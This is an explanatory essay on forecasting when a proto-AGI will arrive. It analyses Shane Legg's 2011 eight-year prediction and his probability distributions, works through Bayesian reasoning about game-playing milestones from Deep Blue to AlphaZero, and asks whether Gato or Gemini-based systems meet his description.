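# Forecasting how many years separate current AI from a proto-AGI

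## The question and the 2011 forecast that posed it

A proto-AGI is a single AI system that has many basic abilities, has learnt most of them rather than having them programmed in, and can solve simple problems it has not met before. It is still much less capable than a person. Forecasting a proto-AGI means estimating the number of years between the AI of a given date and the first system that fits this description. Much of the difficulty comes from the description itself, because "basic" and "simple" can be interpreted in many ways.

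On 31 December 2011, Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, wrote that he expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", which means by the end of 2019. The forecast appeared in his yearly blog review of his predictions, where he left his main one, for human-level AI, unchanged. The system he had in mind would see, process sound, control movement and use language, each at a basic level, with abilities "essentially learnt rather than preprogrammed". It would also solve a range of simple problems, including novel ones.

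No AI met that description at the end of 2011, and Legg thought one would within eight years. Some readers of the forecast think DeepMind's Gato met it in 2022, about three years late. If they are right, the distance from current AI to a proto-AGI is now negative.

### Narrow AI, AGI and the ground between

When Legg wrote, most AI researchers worked on narrow AI, systems built for one task or a small family of tasks. The *Announcement* (2011) for AGI-11, that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, describes such systems as "displaying intelligence regarding specific, highly constrained tasks". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. A 2023 TIME profile of Legg credits the physicist Mark Gubrud with first using the term, in 1997, and reports that Legg came up with it independently in 2002.

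A chess program is narrow however well it plays. A proto-AGI might play chess badly, but it would be a single system that could also recognise a cup, follow a spoken request and move an arm. A laboratory with one program that has learnt to see and another that has learnt to transcribe speech has two narrow systems, which could stay separate for years if nobody saw a reason to join them. A forecast of when proto-AGI will arrive therefore partly assumes that somebody will choose to build it.

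One reason to forecast proto-AGI rather than AGI is that it is very hard to check whether a system is AGI. In October 2023 Legg told Patel, in the podcast interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that no single test would convince him. He would want a broad suite of tests with human scores for comparison, and then people looking for things that humans typically manage and the machine does not. He would say "we're probably there" only if those people failed to find any. Proto-AGI is much easier to check, because a judge has only to look for four abilities, ask where they came from, and set some unfamiliar puzzles.

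The nearer target can also be checked sooner. In 2011, Legg's most likely year for human-level AI was 2025, so that forecast couldn't be tested for fourteen years. The proto-AGI forecast was for 2019, and if that year had passed with no learnt system anywhere near able to see, hear, move and talk, the 2025 date would have looked doubtful too. Success by 2019 would be weaker evidence about the 2025 date than failure, because machines might learn basic versions of these abilities quickly and then stall for decades before becoming competent.

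Legg had made a similar forecast in January 2010, in *The Teenies*, his predictions for the coming decade (Legg, 2010). He expected that more groups would start AGI projects, particularly from 2015, and that some would produce "small AGIs" able to learn interesting things but nowhere near human level. He hoped his predictions were specific enough to score in 2020, but the one about small AGIs hardly was. The 2011 forecast is more specific because it names the abilities, but it still sets no pass mark for any of them and attaches no probability to the eight years.

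### Why Legg expected it

Legg had given his reasons for the longer forecast two years earlier, on 7 December 2009. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) discussed computing power, brain research, and learning algorithms, the methods by which a program improves from data or experience.

He had a graph of the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second). He expected the exponential growth to continue for another decade, to about 10¹⁸ by 2020, and then to reach 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that hardware would probably stop being the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would also help them find these, because they could try more ideas and tolerate less efficient ones.

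Legg had spent much of 2009 among neuroscientists and was most impressed by their progress on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from reward. The brain appeared to use a form of temporal-difference learning, a method already familiar in computer science. In this method, the learner predicts how much reward is coming, then corrects that prediction at each step using the reward it has just received and its next prediction. Leading researchers told him they already had a good idea of how the brain's version worked and would understand it within ten years. In a reply to a reader below *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg explained that the brain is a design that works, so every fact about its methods narrows the space that designers have to search.

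Legg called the cortex, the brain's outer layer, the "really tough nut to crack". He expected neuroscientists to be of little use to AGI designers on this problem for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would solve it without their help, and that within ten years work on deep belief networks (an early kind of many-layered neural network) and several related methods would produce something powerful enough to fill the cortex's role.

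The forecast rests on that guess. Fifty years of data supported the computing trend, and people in the field had at least vouched for the claim about reinforcement learning, but Legg offered no curve or survey for the learning algorithms. The guess also seems to connect the two forecasts, though he does not say so. Ten years from December 2009 is the end of 2019, the same deadline he later gave the proto-AGI, and learnt vision, hearing and language would require more or less a machine substitute for the cortex.

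In a talk that October, Legg presented the same three reasons as assumptions about the early 2020s: desktop computers would run at 10¹⁵ FLOPS, there would be powerful algorithms of the deep-belief kind, and researchers would have a fair understanding of reinforcement learning in the brain (Wood, 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*). Many groups would then be working on brain-like designs, and the promising ones would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. MC-AIXI, a general learner he described in the same talk, shows the starting point for his forecast. It could learn tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors, small mazes and simple computer games such as Pac-Man, with no expert play built in, and its developers were starting it on draughts.

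Legg's date is older than most of this argument. He told Patel that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He came to believe that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, that this growth would make scalable algorithms more and more valuable, and that people would therefore probably find some. During the 2020s it should then become possible to train a model on significantly more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. That early version included no neuroscience, and when Legg later spent a year on the subject, his most likely date stayed at 2025, where it had been for a decade. The neuroscience may have been a second line of evidence that confirmed the first, or Legg may have been collecting reasons for a date he already had. His prediction about data held up. By October 2023 he could say that models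 were training on more than a human lifetime's worth.

### Reading the dates

Legg stated his forecast for human-level AGI as a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of a forecaster's belief over the possible years. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year with half the belief on each side. The mean is the average of the years, weighted by their probability. A 90% range usually leaves 5% of the belief before its first year and 5% after its last.

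Legg used a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This suits arrival dates because the wait cannot be negative but can overrun by decades, so the curve has a long tail on the late side. The mode, median and mean are the same on a symmetrical bell curve, but here the tail makes the median later than the mode and the mean later still. Legg's mode was 2025 and his mean was 2028, and he attributed the difference to the probability he gave to the years from 2030 to 2040.

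Those two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve, once one assumes a year to count from. Take 2009, when he first worked them out. The mode is then 16 years away and the mean 19. Let μ and σ² be the mean and the variance of the logarithm of the wait. For any log-normal distribution,

mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2).

Dividing the mean by the mode removes μ and leaves 19/16 = e^(3σ²/2), so σ² = (2/3) ln(19/16) ≈ 0.115 and σ ≈ 0.34. The median is 16 × e^0.115, or 17.9 years, which is around 2027. The 90% range extends 1.645σ to either side of μ, so its ends are the median divided and multiplied by about 1.745. These are 10.3 and 31.3 years, or roughly 2019 to 2040. Counting from 2011 instead shifts each end by about half a year.

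Legg also stated ranges directly, and they do not match this curve or each other. In 2009 he gave a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. In a 2011 interview for the discussion site LessWrong, he gave the years by which he thought human-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being developed, assuming no catastrophe halted progress.

| Chance that human-level AGI has arrived | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
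|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal curve, mode 2025 and mean 2028 | 2019 | 2021 | 2027 | 2037 | 2040 |
| Stated 90% range, 2009 (taking 5% at each end) | 2018 | | | | 2036 |
| Interview answers, 2011 | | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | |

The 2009 range, 2018 to 2036, differs fairly little from the curve, which puts about 87% of its probability in those years, close to the 90% he claimed. However, the curve also puts 11% after 2036. He may have drawn his belief freehand and only later chosen a log-normal that nearly fit it.

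The interview answers leave a 10% chance that AGI arrives after 2050, while the curve leaves less than 1%. Counted from 2011, the three answers also lie close to a log-normal curve, but one with about twice the σ, a mode near 2022 and a mean near 2032. So within about two years, the forecaster published nearly the same central estimate with two very different degrees of confidence, though he described his view as unchanged. People quote the central estimate, but how sure he was of it is much harder to determine.

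Carl Shulman, commenting on the 2009 post, questioned Legg's 90% confidence in an eighteen-year window. He doubted that people of similar ability and knowledge would give estimates so close together, and if they did not, he thought Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before being that confident. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that he knew few people who followed all of theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends. The handful he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he granted that they were quite likely a biased sample. Of Tenenbaum, he wrote "Let's hope that he's right", but he thought cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI.

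Shulman's argument is the stronger one here. Agreement among people chosen because they share one's view of what matters is weak evidence for a narrow range. But his objection doesn't challenge the central date, and the wider ranges given in 2011 address much of it.

Legg has kept to 50% by 2028 ever since. He repeated it in September 2026, for what he now calls minimal AGI, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which relays a Financial Times interview. In the same interview, he said it was too early to declare AGI achieved. Excluding the years that had passed without AGI, the 2009 curve gives a less than 30% chance that it arrives between that September and the end of 2028. Someone who still says 50% has either become more optimistic than the curve or is forecasting something easier to achieve.

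### The steps of an estimate

Estimating how many years away a proto-AGI is requires the same work as estimating how far away a more advanced AI is. Legg did some of that work with numbers and some by intuition.

1. Fix the target. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), examines the annual State of AI Report, which closed its 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition, so that nobody can say what would count as a miss. By contrast LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters, defines AGI beforehand: better than top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The State of AI Report does have a sound rule for scoring, which is that a forecast with several conditions must meet all of them and not just the easiest. Under that rule a system that sees and talks but cannot control movement fails Legg's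 description of 2011.

2. Place present systems against the target. One test will not do, because a specialised program may beat it while remaining useless at everything else. Tyler, in *How long before superintelligence?*, recommends several tests from different domains, among them strategy games, robot control, speech recognition and translation.

3. Measure the pace. Tyler would plot machine scores on those tests over time, as people could once do with the ratings of chess computers. Computing power is easier to plot, but he treats it as giving only the earliest possible date, since software tends to lag behind the hardware it runs on.

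4. Convert the gap into years. If a score rises by 10 points a year and the target is 30 points off, the distance is three years. If the measured quantity doubles every six months and has to grow eightfold, that is three doublings, or eighteen months. Both sums assume that the pace holds and that the score tracks the target, and doubt about either belongs in the width of the range. Legg showed no such sum for learning algorithms, the part he thought decisive.

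5. Correct for past error. Legg reviewed his forecast every year and left it alone. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of other people's forecasts and found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen would have done pretty well. Superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most, so their dates need moving the other way.

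## What chess, quiz and video-game victories say about the distance

Few measures of AI progress are easy to plot year by year, so people have often judged the distance by milestones, single public achievements such as beating a champion at a game. The best-known milestones between 1997 and 2017 belong to IBM's Deep Blue and Watson and DeepMind's Atari learner, AlphaGo and AlphaZero. None of these systems met Legg's 2011 description of a proto-AGI, so by that description proto-AGI was still in the future after each victory. A victory should change an estimate more if the system learnt its skill than if people programmed it, and more still if one trained system covers several tasks or if what it learnt on one task helps it with another, which researchers call transfer.

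### Deep Blue and Watson

In May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through sequences of moves. It tried its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those and so on, and scored the position at the end of each sequence by how good it looked. It then played the move that led to the best score it could force. A shortcut called alpha-beta search let it skip sequences that could not change its choice. According to Deep Blue's design slides from Hot Chips, a computer chip conference, it searched an average of 200 million positions per second on 30 linked computers with 16 chess chips each.

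The numbers came from an evaluation function, which adds up features of the position, such as each side's material and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. Deep Blue's engineers supplied the features. They set out to include every evaluation term in the chess books, added terms for every known weakness of chess computers, and left connections for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) classes Deep Blue with programs so closely tuned to chess that moving them to another problem takes significant human effort.

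Some researchers had doubts even then, judging by titles such as "Deep Blue is Still an Infant" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough" in AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), a collection of workshop papers on what the match meant for AI.

Watson's game, the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was much broader. Its clues use everyday language, including puns, and can be about almost anything. Contestants have a few seconds to decide whether to answer, and a wrong answer costs them money. Ferrucci, who led the project, watched Watson defeat two champions on 14 January 2011, a month before the broadcast (Ferrucci, 2013).

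Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) describe in *Building Watson* how the system analysed the wording of each clue, searched its stored texts and databases, and collected several hundred candidate answers. A filter that needed little computation cut these to about a hundred, and more than 50 scoring modules then rated each remaining candidate against further evidence. Suppose the clue asks who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, and a search finds a sentence reporting that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A module that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon about equally. Another module compares grammatical structure and rates Nixon higher, because he is the object of the pardoning. A model trained on questions with known answers then combined all the scores into a confidence estimate, which Watson used in deciding whether to press the buzzer.

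People wrote Watson's modules, and machine learning set the weights between them. A core team of about 20 people developed Watson over three years, running more than 5,500 experiments that averaged about 2,000 processor-hours each, or some 11 million in all. The contest excluded clues that depended on pictures or sound.

In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a roadmap that grew out of a 2009 workshop, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) argued that both IBM systems were narrow. Their first requirement for AGI was that it take on new tasks without being reprogrammed. Moving Watson to insurance or call-centre support would have required significant reprogramming, along with people to score the relevant data. They compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. They also noted that Watson, which had never visited Chicago's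 two airports, fumbled a question that any American frequent flier could have answered. That example is weaker, since people learn a lot about airports from reading.

Ferrucci and colleagues at IBM had already tested how well Watson's technology adapted to other questions, using some from TREC, a research competition whose questions are worded more simply than those on *Jeopardy!*. In 2010 the technology got 51% of them right before any adaptation, while two systems that researchers had built with TREC in mind had scored below 50%. Adaptation raised the figure to 67%. In an earlier version of the experiment, the team had taken a few weeks to find and add the TREC components, and then retrained the final weighting. So the brain-surgery comparison exaggerates the difficulty of moving Watson from one set of factual questions to another, though it is more accurate for moves to a different kind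 of work.

IBM intended to move Watson into other fields. Ferrucci's slide presentation *Building Watson* (2010) listed healthcare among the areas where the technology would help customers, and his team had begun adapting it to medicine before the quiz match. The 2011 draft of the roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, used healthcare as its example of a field that Watson could not enter without reprogramming, though the published version uses insurance instead.

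Watson's record in medicine was poor. MD Anderson Cancer Center spent about $62 million on a cancer adviser built on Watson and shelved it before it reached routine use. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business. Hospital projects fail for many reasons, and MD Anderson changed its records system during this one, so the failure is weaker evidence about the technology than a controlled test would be. But the quiz victory did not mean that a competent medical adviser was a few years off.

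### The Atari learner

In February 2015, DeepMind published a program that learnt to play Atari video games from the screen. Legg was one of its authors. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, gave the program the last four frames of the picture, the score, the number of lives left and the number of available actions, but not what the actions did. A many-layered neural network turned the picture into one number per action, Q(s, a). This predicts the total future reward if the program takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. When an action earned a reward r and led to a new situation s′, the program moved its prediction towards

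r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

This is a form of the temporal-difference learning that had impressed Legg in 2009. It tends to become unstable with a large neural network, so DeepMind added two remedies. The program stored its most recent million frames and learnt from random samples of them, rather than only from what had just happened. It also calculated its targets with an older copy of the network, which it replaced from time to time.

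On 29 of 49 games, the program achieved more than 75% of a professional games tester's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero. To reach those scores, it played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, roughly 450 times as long as the tester, who practised for around two hours. It also did badly at games that need long plans, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, announced DeepMind's Atari program as the first demonstration of "a general purpose learning agent" that could be trained from raw pixels to actions on a wide variety of tasks. This is a fair description of the program before training, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the 49 games, and the one that mastered Boxing had no training on Breakout. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) explained in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* that researchers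 typically got their Atari results by copying an untrained system and training each copy on a single game.

The Atari result was still closer than either IBM victory to Legg's guess that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex. The Atari system combined a many-layered network, which learnt to see well enough to act, with the kind of reinforcement learning he had expected to matter.

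### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the trend

Go has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's approach, and nobody had found a good way to write down what makes a position strong. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. The training used games between human experts and then games the program played against itself. The resulting program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. Its makers noted that people had thought this was at least a decade away. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

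Whether this was a jump in progress depends on what one compares it with. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), published the day before the Lee match, notes that AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, more than any Go program before it. DeepMind's tests showed that hardware alone raised the program's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. A gap of 800 points means that the stronger side should win about 99% of the time. With 48 processors and a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly better than the leading programs Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no better than Zen's newest version. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while a rival program at Facebook had one or two.

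Forecasts of computer Go had been better than the headlines suggested. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and expected superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had thought a win was about a decade away. Brundage thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the raw trend, but that trend came from small teams with limited hardware. He wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether AlphaGo beat a trend properly adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

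His adjustment is reasonable, but he had no results for the rival programs on equal hardware, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from better algorithms. Some of it clearly did, because Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo's networks played at the level of the best existing search programs without using search.

DeepMind then removed most of what was specific to Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules of a game and no human games to study. Its network takes a position and outputs move probabilities **p** and an expected result v. A search uses these to explore promising lines and returns improved probabilities **π**. The program plays itself to the end of the game, records the result z, and adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

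(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises move choices that differ from those of the search, and the last keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to imitate.

AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi (Japanese chess) program Elmo in less than two. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the practice games. In 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that played chess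 could not play shogi.

| System | Where the skill came from | What one trained system could do | What carried over | Years before Gato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | People wrote the evaluation | Chess | Nothing | 25 |
| Watson, 2011 | People wrote the modules, and learning weighted them | Factual questions | Some skill, to another set of questions | 11 |
| Atari learner, 2015 | Learnt from pixels and score | One Atari game | The algorithm | 7 |
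| AlphaGo, 2016 | Learnt from human games and self-play, with some hand-built features | Go | Much of the method, to AlphaZero | 6 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Learnt from self-play, given the rules | One board game | The algorithm | 5 |

The last column shows how long each distance turned out to be, assuming DeepMind's Gato met Legg's description in 2022. If Gato didn't meet it, the distances were longer.

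### Legg's milestone for games

In the 2011 LessWrong interview, the interviewer asked Legg for a milestone that would make him expect human-level AI within five years. He found the question difficult, but answered that "we'll be getting close" once a machine can learn a very wide range of games from a stream of perception and transfer its understanding from one game to another. This was a milestone for human-level AI rather than for a proto-AGI.

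Researchers achieved much of the first half within four years. The Atari learner played 49 varied games from raw pixels, but it used a separate network for each game and received no sound. AlphaZero is weaker evidence here because it received the board in coded form and didn't need to perceive anything.

The second half has taken much longer. In 2016 Brundage wrote that researchers had so far shown "general approaches for building narrow systems", and that transfer learning had not yet had a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo. He then gave a 70% chance that something really impressive would happen in transfer learning during 2017. He and an expert he consulted later judged that it hadn't. In the same set of forecasts, he correctly predicted the best median Atari score by extending a graph, although the winning system used much more computing power than earlier ones. He had no graph for transfer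 learning, and later attributed the miss to how much researchers had been talking about the subject.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish achievements that are easily confused. Researchers may reuse one learning algorithm on many games, as with AlphaZero, or train one network, with a single set of weights, to play many games. Neither achievement shows that the network can play a game that is new to it.

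Single networks that play many games now exist, and Gato was an early example. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained one on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. They extracted the players' button presses and taught the network to imitate them. On games it had not seen, this training raised task success by up to 52% relative to a network trained from scratch. In the best case, a network that would have succeeded at 40% of its tasks would succeed at about 61%. The training gives the network a head start on a new game, but not mastery of it.

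Other agents have gone further on particular games. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports scores near or above human level on most of the unfamiliar browser games in its test, but these were the best of at least five runs, which overstates the ability of an inconsistent player. The agent in *Player-1* (2026) walked through city streets, approached a target, got into a vehicle and drove it in *Watch Dogs 2*, a commercial game absent from its training. Many games share these actions, so the demonstration shows that the agent's control skills transfer, but it is little evidence of whether the agent could work out an unusual set of rules. *Evolving Pixel-Based Game Agent* (2026) describes an agent that learns complicated strategy games such as *Civilization V* from pixels, finding out for itself which parts of the screen respond, and reports that it adapts to unseen games.

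Legg specified "understanding", and it remains doubtful whether AI has achieved that part. An agent that transfers understanding well should be able to work out both the goal and the controls of an unfamiliar game without instructions, which is what the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests. Nobody has yet met Legg's milestone on a strict reading, but on a generous one somebody met it in 2025 or 2026. The five years in the interviewer's question would then put human-level AI at around 2030 or 2031.

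### When a victory should shorten an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how much a milestone should matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the distance to proto-AGI is short, say under ten years, and an 80% chance that it is long. Then a machine wins some famous contest. The new probability that the distance is short is

P(short | win) = P(win | short) P(short) / [P(win | short) P(short) + P(win | long) P(long)].

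If the victory was equally likely whether the distance was short or long, the forecaster should stay at 20%, however impressive the match was. Now suppose that the victory had probability 0.8 if the distance is short and 0.3 if it is long. The probability of a short distance then doubles to (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.16/0.40 = 40%. These numbers are invented, but the method makes forecasters state how likely the victory was in each case, which they usually leave vague.

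Forecasters who count a win as evidence that the distance is short must also count a loss as evidence that it is long. With the same numbers, a loss had probability 0.2 if the distance is short and 0.7 if it is long, so a loss should have lowered the probability of a short distance from 20% to about 7%.

Deep Blue's victory probably should have changed forecasts very little. Faster chips and more chess knowledge were going to beat the world champion at some point, whether general AI was ten years away or a hundred. The Atari result should have changed them more, because a proto-AGI would need to combine learnt vision with learnt action, and early success at this was less likely if learning algorithms were about to stall. Brundage's points about hardware and effort make AlphaGo's victory weaker evidence that proto-AGI is near, because a large team with a record-breaking computer had a good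 chance of winning at Go even if proto-AGI was far off.

A second victory by a similar system is usually weaker evidence than the first. If the forecaster who gives a short distance a 40% probability treats AlphaZero as new evidence as strong as AlphaGo, the estimate rises to 64%. But AlphaZero came from the same company and used much the same method, so after AlphaGo its success was likely whether the distance was short or long. If the probability of that success was by then 0.9 given a short distance and 0.8 given a long one, the estimate rises only to 43%.

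### The route through language

One reply is that the systems now closest to general AI are large language models, which learnt by predicting text and were only later applied to games. A forecaster in 2016 who watched only Go and Atari would have missed the work that led to them. Luo and colleagues describe how researchers have recently tested two of these models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on unfamiliar games, and how developers have used them to build new ones. An Anthropic engineer reported that Fable produced the first version of a playable shooter from one prompt in about eight hours.

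The same calculation can include the objection. Suppose that, if the distance was short, there was only a one-in-four chance that the first proto-AGI would come from game-playing methods. If it was going to come from other methods, a win at Go was no more likely than it would have been with a long distance, so the probability of a win was 0.3. The overall probability of the win given a short distance is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425. Since the probability given a long distance is 0.3, the win raises the forecaster's probability of a short distance from 20% to only 26%, compared with 40% in the earlier calculation.

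The game results still provided some evidence about AI beyond games. Brundage took AlphaGo as a sign that deep reinforcement learning improves with larger hardware and more data, and that neural networks could handle tasks people regard as thinking. He asked whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced an assistant with great command of language, trained on its huge stores of data. He said the question was difficult to answer, so although AlphaGo's victory led him to consider the right possibility, he couldn't use it to predict a date.

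Reinforcement learning has also come back into use, now applied to pretrained models. With only general pretraining, the two models in *Player-1* were poor at controlling a game character. The smaller completed 9% of 300 Minecraft tasks and the larger 8%. Training on examples of play raised these scores to 11% and 23%, and reinforcement learning then raised them to 38% and 41%. Most of the smaller model's skill came from the kind of learning that DeepMind had used on Atari. Legg's description includes basic movement control as well as language, and the game milestones may have been a better guide to movement control than to the other abilities.

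## Which systems already fit a description of proto-AGI

Legg's eight years ended on 31 December 2019. By then machines had learnt basic versions of all four abilities on his list, but no single system had all of them. Neural networks could recognise objects in photographs and transcribe speech. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs, and the company's robot hand could turn the faces of a Rubik's cube.

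The nearest attempt was probably MultiModel, from 2017. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a single network that learnt eight tasks involving speech, images and text, including image classification and translation. It did not control movement.

Legg's system would also solve simple problems it had not met before. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles that test this ability, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds on average. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. The winning program searched through combinations of operations that people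 had written by hand. So Legg's proto-AGI had not yet arrived around the time of his deadline, since even the best puzzle-solver was weak and had learnt little of its skill.

### Gato

On 12 May 2022, DeepMind published Gato, a network that used one set of weights to play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Reed and colleagues trained it on 604 tasks, whereas DeepMind's 2015 Atari system needed a separate network for each game.

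Gato is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Reed and colleagues converted Gato's other inputs and outputs into the same kind of sequence. Each text token becomes a number below 32,000, and each button press becomes a whole number below 1,024. Gato scales each joint angle or motor force to between −1 and 1, sorts it into one of 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the bin's number. It cuts pictures into 16-by-16-pixel squares, and a small image network converts each square into the form the transformer uses for words.

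Gato represents each moment of a game or robot task as a short sequence of tokens for the observation, a separator, and the action. It reads the observation and predicts the tokens of the next action one at a time. Software converts these tokens into a button press or an arm movement, and the resulting observation is added to the end of the sequence.

Training reduces the quantity

−Σ m(l) log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1)),

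where s_l is the token at position l, p is the probability that the network gave it after reading the earlier tokens, and the sum runs over all positions. The factor m(l) is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learnt to predict words and actions, and used pictures and sensor readings only as context. It did no trial-and-error learning of its own. For the simulated tasks, DeepMind recorded specialist agents while they were learning each one. Gato then imitated the better recordings, those that scored at least 80% as well as the specialist at its best.

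Gato scored at least half as well as the specialist on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play counts as zero. It equalled or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games. With the real arm, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as reliably as a system built only for stacking, succeeding 24.5% of the time with one set of shapes and 66.5% with another. It was weakest at conversation, where Reed and colleagues admit that its replies were often "superficial or factually incorrect".

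"A Generalist Agent" also reports a test of whether Gato's training helps it learn new tasks. The researchers trained a smaller version of Gato on data that excluded four tasks, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a limited number of demonstrations of each one. Broad earlier training helped with swinging up a pole and with a simulated assembly task. Earlier training on only pictures and text didn't help with the pole and made performance on the assembly task worse. In the Atari game Boxing, a network with no earlier training did better than every version that had some.

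Gato did better in a test on the real robot. All of its robot data showed red blocks being stacked on blue ones, and the new task was to stack blue on green. After fine-tuning on some simulated demonstrations and 500 real ones, which took under three hours to collect, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's skills therefore sometimes carried over to a task similar to one it knew, but it still generally needed more training for a new task. It could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few to learn a new task by reading demonstrations.

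### Was the 2011 forecast right?

If Gato counts as proto-AGI, it arrived two years and four months later than Legg predicted. He had allowed eight years, and it took about ten years and four months, or 30% longer. Some readers put the delay at three years because they date Gato by its journal publication in November 2022.

The delay may have been due more to a lack of interest than a lack of ability. Transformers dated from 2017, GPT-2 was slightly larger than Gato, and Gato took about four days to train. A determined team could perhaps have built something similar by the end of 2019, though without some of Gato's components, such as its method of cutting images into squares, which came from work published in 2020.

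There are good reasons not to count Gato. Legg's list included basic sound processing, and the data that Reed and colleagues list contains no sound. If a system must meet every condition in a forecast, that alone rules Gato out. There is also little evidence that Gato can solve novel problems, since unfamiliar block shapes are only mildly novel. Legg had also predicted an "impressive" system, and Gato gets facts wrong as a chatbot, which isn't very impressive. When Patel brought up Gato in October 2023, Legg didn't mention his old forecast. He said it was "early days" for models that combine many kinds of input, and that the next landmark would be models that understand speech, pictures and video together.

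Sound came soon afterwards, with Google's Gemini models, which have accepted sound, pictures and text since their first release in December 2023. Work on robot control continued in the same period. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a successor to Gato's robot work that controls several kinds of robot. A user shows it a picture of the finished task, and after fine-tuning on a small set of human demonstrations, it practises alone to collect more data. In March 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics, which builds on Gemini 2.0 and adds robot movements to its outputs. If Gemini 2.0 and its robot version count as one system, that system combined all four abilities by then, a little over five years after the deadline. A strict judge would want to check that the robot version can still process sound.

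General-purpose models now do fairly well on robotics tests without being specialized for robots. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports results from a trial benchmark of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. Good understanding and planning can raise a model's score even if it has little skill at moving joints, so these results are only moderate evidence of movement control. However, Legg asked only for basic control, which Gato already had.

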